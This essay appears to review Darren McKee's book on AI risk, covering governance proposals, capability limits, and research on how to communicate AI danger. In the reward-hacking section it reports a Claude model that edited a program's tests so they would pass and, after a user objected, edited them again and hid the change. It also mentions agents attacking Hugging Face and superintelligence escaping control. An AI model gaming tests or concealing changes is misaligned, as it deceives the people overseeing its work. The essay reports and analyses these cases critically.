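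**Compute governance.** McKee wants governments to know who has enough chips to build the most powerful systems, and what type of chips they have. Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its requirement that companies report large domestic training runs ended when Biden's executive order was revoked.

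### Checks and predictions before training

Greenberg doubted that transparency rules and tests would prevent AGI or reveal that it was about to arrive. A system might leap from reasonably intelligent to superintelligent, and tests that worked on earlier models might fail. McKee agreed that such leaps were a primary concern. He proposed that companies pass safety checks before training a model as well as before releasing it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for this, because the agents ran on experimental models, so a check before release would have come too late to stop the attack.

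He also suggested that before training a model, companies put on record what they expect it to be able to do, given the computing power involved, much as scientists register a trial in advance. Someone would later compare the predictions with the results. A company that was mostly right would earn some trust, while one that was badly wrong would have shown that it didn't understand what it was building, and would get less freedom to build the next model.

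McKee did not say how to score the predictions. If only missed abilities counted against a company, it could game the scoring by predicting every ability it could think of. One remedy is to ask for probabilities and use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the ability appeared and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company gives each of ten abilities a 90% chance and only three appear. It scores 0.01 on each of those three and 0.81 on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.57. A company that knew nothing and gave every ability a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

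Abilities that nobody thought to list are a harder problem for the scheme. Greenberg gave the example of developers who trained models to produce human-like text and then discovered that the models could also solve simple maths problems and write code. A regulator could count such surprises against the company, but only after the model existed. McKee's idea therefore offers protection only if a company's small mistakes come before its large ones.

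### OpenAI's perplexity limit and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. McKee also distinguishes alignment from control.

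As their yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token), and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss was about 0.76. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

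Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI did report a costly pause in September in the training and testing of its most capable models, but the company itself chose when to stop and resume.

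Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, which later rewards the model for good results. Kaplan also warned that companies under a pretraining limit would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

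OpenAI's record supports him. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining scores also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

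OpenAI's proposal would restrict a company when its model became too capable for the available safeguards, while McKee's would restrict a company that could not predict what its models would do. Loss is convenient for setting a limit because it is a single number, but a regulator would still have to know which dangerous abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted this. If Yudkowsky is right, the companies would have done badly on McKee's test, and nobody yet knows where to set OpenAI's limit.

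### Bolder plans

McCluskey mainly complains that McKee's policies are too modest. McKee calls for a moonshot to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade", but McCluskey thinks the proposed policies would mostly make people think 10% more carefully before carrying on as they were. The Apollo programme could hire rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise, whereas the many people who consider themselves experts on alignment disagree about which solutions are promising. McKee offers no way to decide whom to trust, and more funding would not settle that. McCluskey doesn't call this a serious flaw in the book, because he thinks the leading safety plans are not much better.

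The Future of Life Institute's own list from April 2023 supports him on that point. Six of its seven recommendations closely match McKee's: outside audits, control of computing power, liability, protection against model leaks, research funding and standards for AI-generated content. The seventh is to set up national AI agencies.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil of the campaign group Control AI wanted much more. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published in October, proposed that only a single international research consortium be allowed to use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. This limit was a hundredth of the amount at which Biden's order required companies to report. Above a second, lower threshold, companies would have to show in advance that a model was safe. Governments would also practise emergency shutdowns, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT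 for a few minutes.

Miotti and Wasil object to voluntary commitments because such commitments assume that AI is safe until an auditor proves otherwise, and because nobody can enforce them. The White House accord also lacks enforcement. Miotti and Wasil's own plan had problems too. They conceded that experts did not know how to show that a powerful model was safe, so for the time being their lower threshold would have worked as a ban. They also acknowledged that better algorithms would make a fixed limit less effective, and in 2026 a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz wrote that much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently. They hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley Park summit, but that did not happen. McKee's policies would do less, but governments and companies have adopted weak versions of several of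 them.

### Cooperation between the United States and China

McKee thinks that international agreement is worth attempting even if it has only a 10% chance of working. Besides the treaties on nuclear weapons, he cited the ban on landmines and the repair of the ozone layer. The landmine ban is a discouraging precedent for AI, since neither the United States nor China has joined it. The ozone agreement included both, but industry had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and countries racing to build the most capable AI have no obvious substitute for AI.

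The American and Chinese governments held a first round of formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McKee had hoped for a mixed success, and this agreement is a modest start, though it put no limit on the AI systems either country may train.

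## How to explain AI risk to general readers

McKee wrote *Uncontrollable* for people with no background in science. He explained in comments on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, that a book aimed at scientific readers may lose everyone else, but a clear and engaging general book is unlikely to lose the scientists.

### Everyday examples

McKee told Clearer Thinking that most of the ideas behind AI safety are not specific to AI. He would take a concern from the debate, find the general idea in it, and open a chapter with that idea in a familiar setting before turning to AI. He tried his examples on acquaintances who knew nothing about the subject. He also cut the jargon and nearly all discussion of consciousness. The book leaves out the "orthogonality thesis" (the claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal) and explains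 probability through weather forecasts. Each chapter ends with a handful of key messages for readers who lose their place or forget something.

McKee explains reward hacking with the example of a host who runs out of time while tidying up for a party and stuffs the remaining clutter into a closet. The host wanted a clean home, but the guests see only the rooms they walk through, and hiding the clutter takes far less work than sorting it. Similarly, if developers reward an AI for work that looks right to whoever checks it, the AI can get as much reward for hiding a mistake as for fixing it.

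The idea is easy to grasp because almost every reader has done something like this. But the host knows what is in the closet, so readers may conclude that an AI can cheat only if it intends to deceive someone. Playfun paused Tetris without any such intention. Some newer systems have behaved more like the host. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a Claude model that edited a program's tests to make them easier to pass. When a user objected, it apologised, then edited the tests again and hid the change better.

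To illustrate the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence, McKee also asks readers to compare themselves with the four-year-old they used to be. The adult is a kind of superintelligence next to that child, who could not have imagined what the adult would be able to do. For instance, a four-year-old trying to get biscuits out of a locked cupboard may suggest pulling harder, while an adult could call a locksmith, take the door off its hinges or buy more biscuits. The child would be wrong to think the biscuits were safe just because they couldn't think of a way in.

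The comparison between adults and four-year-olds is a good reason not to treat our failure to imagine a danger as evidence that we are safe. It doesn't show what a superintelligence would want, and on that point it is rather reassuring, since most adults look after four-year-olds.

### Vivid scenarios and abstract warnings

Greenberg said writers on AI risk face a dilemma. A vivid story of how AI causes a catastrophe will very likely be wrong in its details, and critics can fairly say so, but without a story, readers have trouble imagining what the writer is worried about. McKee agreed, and said that just telling people an AI will be smarter than everyone doesn't help them understand its power.

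The probabilities of the steps in a detailed story multiply, as with McKee's three planks. A story with five steps, each 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 17% chance of coming true. But showing that one story is unlikely doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because there may be other routes to it. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. These numbers are invented, and a writer would still have to justify the probability given to each route.

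McKee has noticed that some people accept that AI is a threat because they saw the *Terminator* films, while others dismiss the idea because the films are fiction.

McKee's short answer to the dilemma is an analogy with chess. He knows he would lose to the world's best chess program, even though he can't say how. In the same way, someone might expect people to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without being able to describe how, so the lack of a detailed story doesn't refute the claim. But chess players start with the same pieces and follow fixed rules, while an AI might start with far fewer resources than the people opposing it and might need slow experiments in the physical world. The analogy also assumes that the AI is an opponent, which McKee has to establish separately. He admitted to Greenberg that the chess answer doesn't fully satisfy everyone, and he favours using several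 messages for different audiences.

### The title and cover

McKee kept robot heads and glowing eyes off the cover because the book hardly deals with robots. He still had to defend its alarming look on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote there that a title and cover have to be both intriguing and easy to understand, and that what intrigues some people will put off others. McKee finds it alarming that the heads of the leading AI companies believe their own product could lead to extinction, and he said this drove the cover. He described the text as more nuanced and cautious.

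This defence works better for the cover than for the title. McKee told Greenberg that all knowledge is probabilistic, yet he left the question mark off the title. Someone who sees the book in a shop and never opens it will come away with a more confident claim than he makes inside.

### How readers received the book

The warmest praise came from people who already took AI risk seriously. In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey called the book "by far the best introduction to AI risk" for people who know little about AI, and judged that its faults reduced its value by maybe 10%. He already knew nearly everything in it, but it led him to reconsider the alignment problem in light of recent evidence. He lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15% to 12%.

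A member of the Effective Altruism Forum recommended *Uncontrollable* as the best introduction to AI risk for 2023 and 2024 and offered to send out free copies. The member already wanted a worldwide moratorium on AGI and noted that McKee stopped short of calling for one.

The Charlatan's reviewer was probably closer to McKee's intended audience. The reviewer found the book a quick read even for people unfamiliar with AI, and called its account of recent developments "genuinely terrifying". But the reviewer also found the book "unnecessarily repetitive at times" because of the key messages. That repetition helps someone who picks up the book once a month, but it may annoy someone who reads it in a weekend.

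Endorsements and sympathetic reviews don't show that *Uncontrollable* persuaded sceptics. Showing that would require surveying readers before and after they read it. McKee says that people who read the book seem to really like it, but that it hasn't reached more people partly because he lacks name recognition, a large following and institutional support.

### How certain should a warning sound?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, had more of all three. They argue that if anyone builds ASI with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes them insisting that this is not hyperbole. The reviewer enjoyed the book but found such absolute statements a little off-putting.

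Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the message may turn some people off, but that someone has to say what is happening and see how the world responds.

Soares thinks the usual caution is misleading the public. He told Clearer Thinking that many people voice dire fears in private and soften them in public. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI. By Soares's account, Hinton has told world leaders that the chance of AI killing everyone is at least 10%, but has put his own estimate nearer 50% and lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

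In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and that a mild request can undermine a dire warning. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who helped draft it thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

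His evidence that blunt speech works comes mostly from responses to advance copies of the book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. This evidence has the same weakness as the praise for McKee's book, because endorsers may think a subject deserves attention without accepting the author's conclusion.

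McKee published his own verdict on LessWrong, in *IABIED Review—An Unfortunate Miss*. He had hoped to recommend the new book in place of his own, but concluded that *Uncontrollable* was the better introduction for readers without a science background. He acknowledged his possible conflict of interest. He liked the refrain that developers grow AI systems instead of building them, and the use of evolution to show how a goal can go astray. (Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and people invented artificial sweeteners.)

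McKee's main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book was that such a bold claim needed far more argument. He thought the book should have been at least 20% longer, with fuller answers to common objections. He disliked most of its parables, some of which involve aliens, and would have used everyday examples. He also found its AI takeover scenario too much like science fiction, and wanted one that started from real events and led to a range of possible outcomes. McKee had avoided this problem himself by not writing a scenario.

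Extra length can also lose readers. One commenter guessed that making the book 20% longer would lose 20% of its readers and raise the share of the rest who were convinced by about 5 percentage points. If the short version has 1,000 readers and convinces 30% of them, it convinces 300 people, while the longer one convinces 35% of 800, or 280. If the short version convinces only 10%, the longer one convinces more people, 120 to 100. McKee replied that the extra length would hardly change the readership, in which case the longer book would convince more people in both examples.

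McKee also objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals. They want to halt AI progress, by bombing data centres if necessary, and to forbid anyone from owning more than eight advanced AI chips outside a monitoring scheme. McKee found the chip limit almost laughable and complained that they never explained how governments could make such measures work. He prefers to argue for safe AI innovation, though he accepts that strict safety requirements might slow development anyway.

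Part of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Soares advises people to say what they believe, which rules out McKee's book for someone who is nearly certain that ASI would kill everyone and Soares's for someone who puts the risk at 10%. The rest is a tactical disagreement about whether a warning should come with demands as drastic as the danger or with ones that governments might accept soon.

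McKee has a low opinion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) as an introduction, but others disagree. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* rejects the book's thesis but calls its first two parts the best available explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience. Albergotti was also unconvinced, but thought the book explained well how little developers understand their models.

### Surveys and experiments on public messages

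*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. The table leaves out one of them, who had heard nothing about the subject before.

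| Earlier familiarity with AI risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the effect look larger than it was. Most people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was also unusually worried. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. The newcomers' response is encouraging for Soares, but there was no control group, and nobody heard a more cautious talk for comparison.

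Other researchers have asked whether to lead with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

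Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. The second idea supports McKee's use of pizza and phones. However, the researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence of either effect for AI. They are also advocates who want to mobilise the public. Their method measures which messages people prefer, so a message could rank last and still persuade many people.

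People's stated preferences can be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial of climate campaign messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but urgent ones worked better. This gives some support to blunt speech, though an urgent message need not express certainty.

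*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered randomised trial of AI messages that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng summarises a large British study that may be the same one. By his account, warnings of extinction largely failed, warnings about warfare and environmental harm did better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

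Ng objects to this kind of research. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But he distrusts organisations that look for whatever message will turn the public against AI. On this point he is closer to Soares than to campaigners who would lead with jobs to win rules against catastrophe. McKee suggested to Greenberg an approach that avoids this problem. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction would each list 5 to 15 policies they want, then work together on any that appear on both lists.

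A real incident may persuade general readers more than any expert's warning. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who registered their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a story most participants had not heard. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

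The result favours scenarios that start from real events over appeals to company leaders' fears, which McKee used to defend his book's cover. It is only suggestive, because Engagious gives no group sizes or scores and changed other parts of the script between rounds. In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### What McKee asks of readers

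McKee warns readers who don't engage with AI that the small groups now making the decisions "will decide your future for you" (*Uncontrollable*, p. 15). He posted the passage on LessWrong.

McKee told Clearer Thinking that individuals can find it hard to have an effect, but that ordinary political advocacy is one of the main ways to do so. He wants readers to contact their representatives and press for safety policies such as audits and licensing. Readers can also tell other people about the issue, volunteer, donate or work in AI safety. He makes a modest case for hope, arguing that many of these problems are unsolved but not necessarily unsolvable, and that people are more likely to find solutions if they look for them.

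Worry alone may not lead people to write that letter. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely linked the threat to those jobs with political action. Engagious found conservatives more open to specific measures than to "more regulation". A letter that asks for government testing of AI systems, or for companies to report dangerous incidents, may therefore work better than one that only asks a representative to regulate AI.
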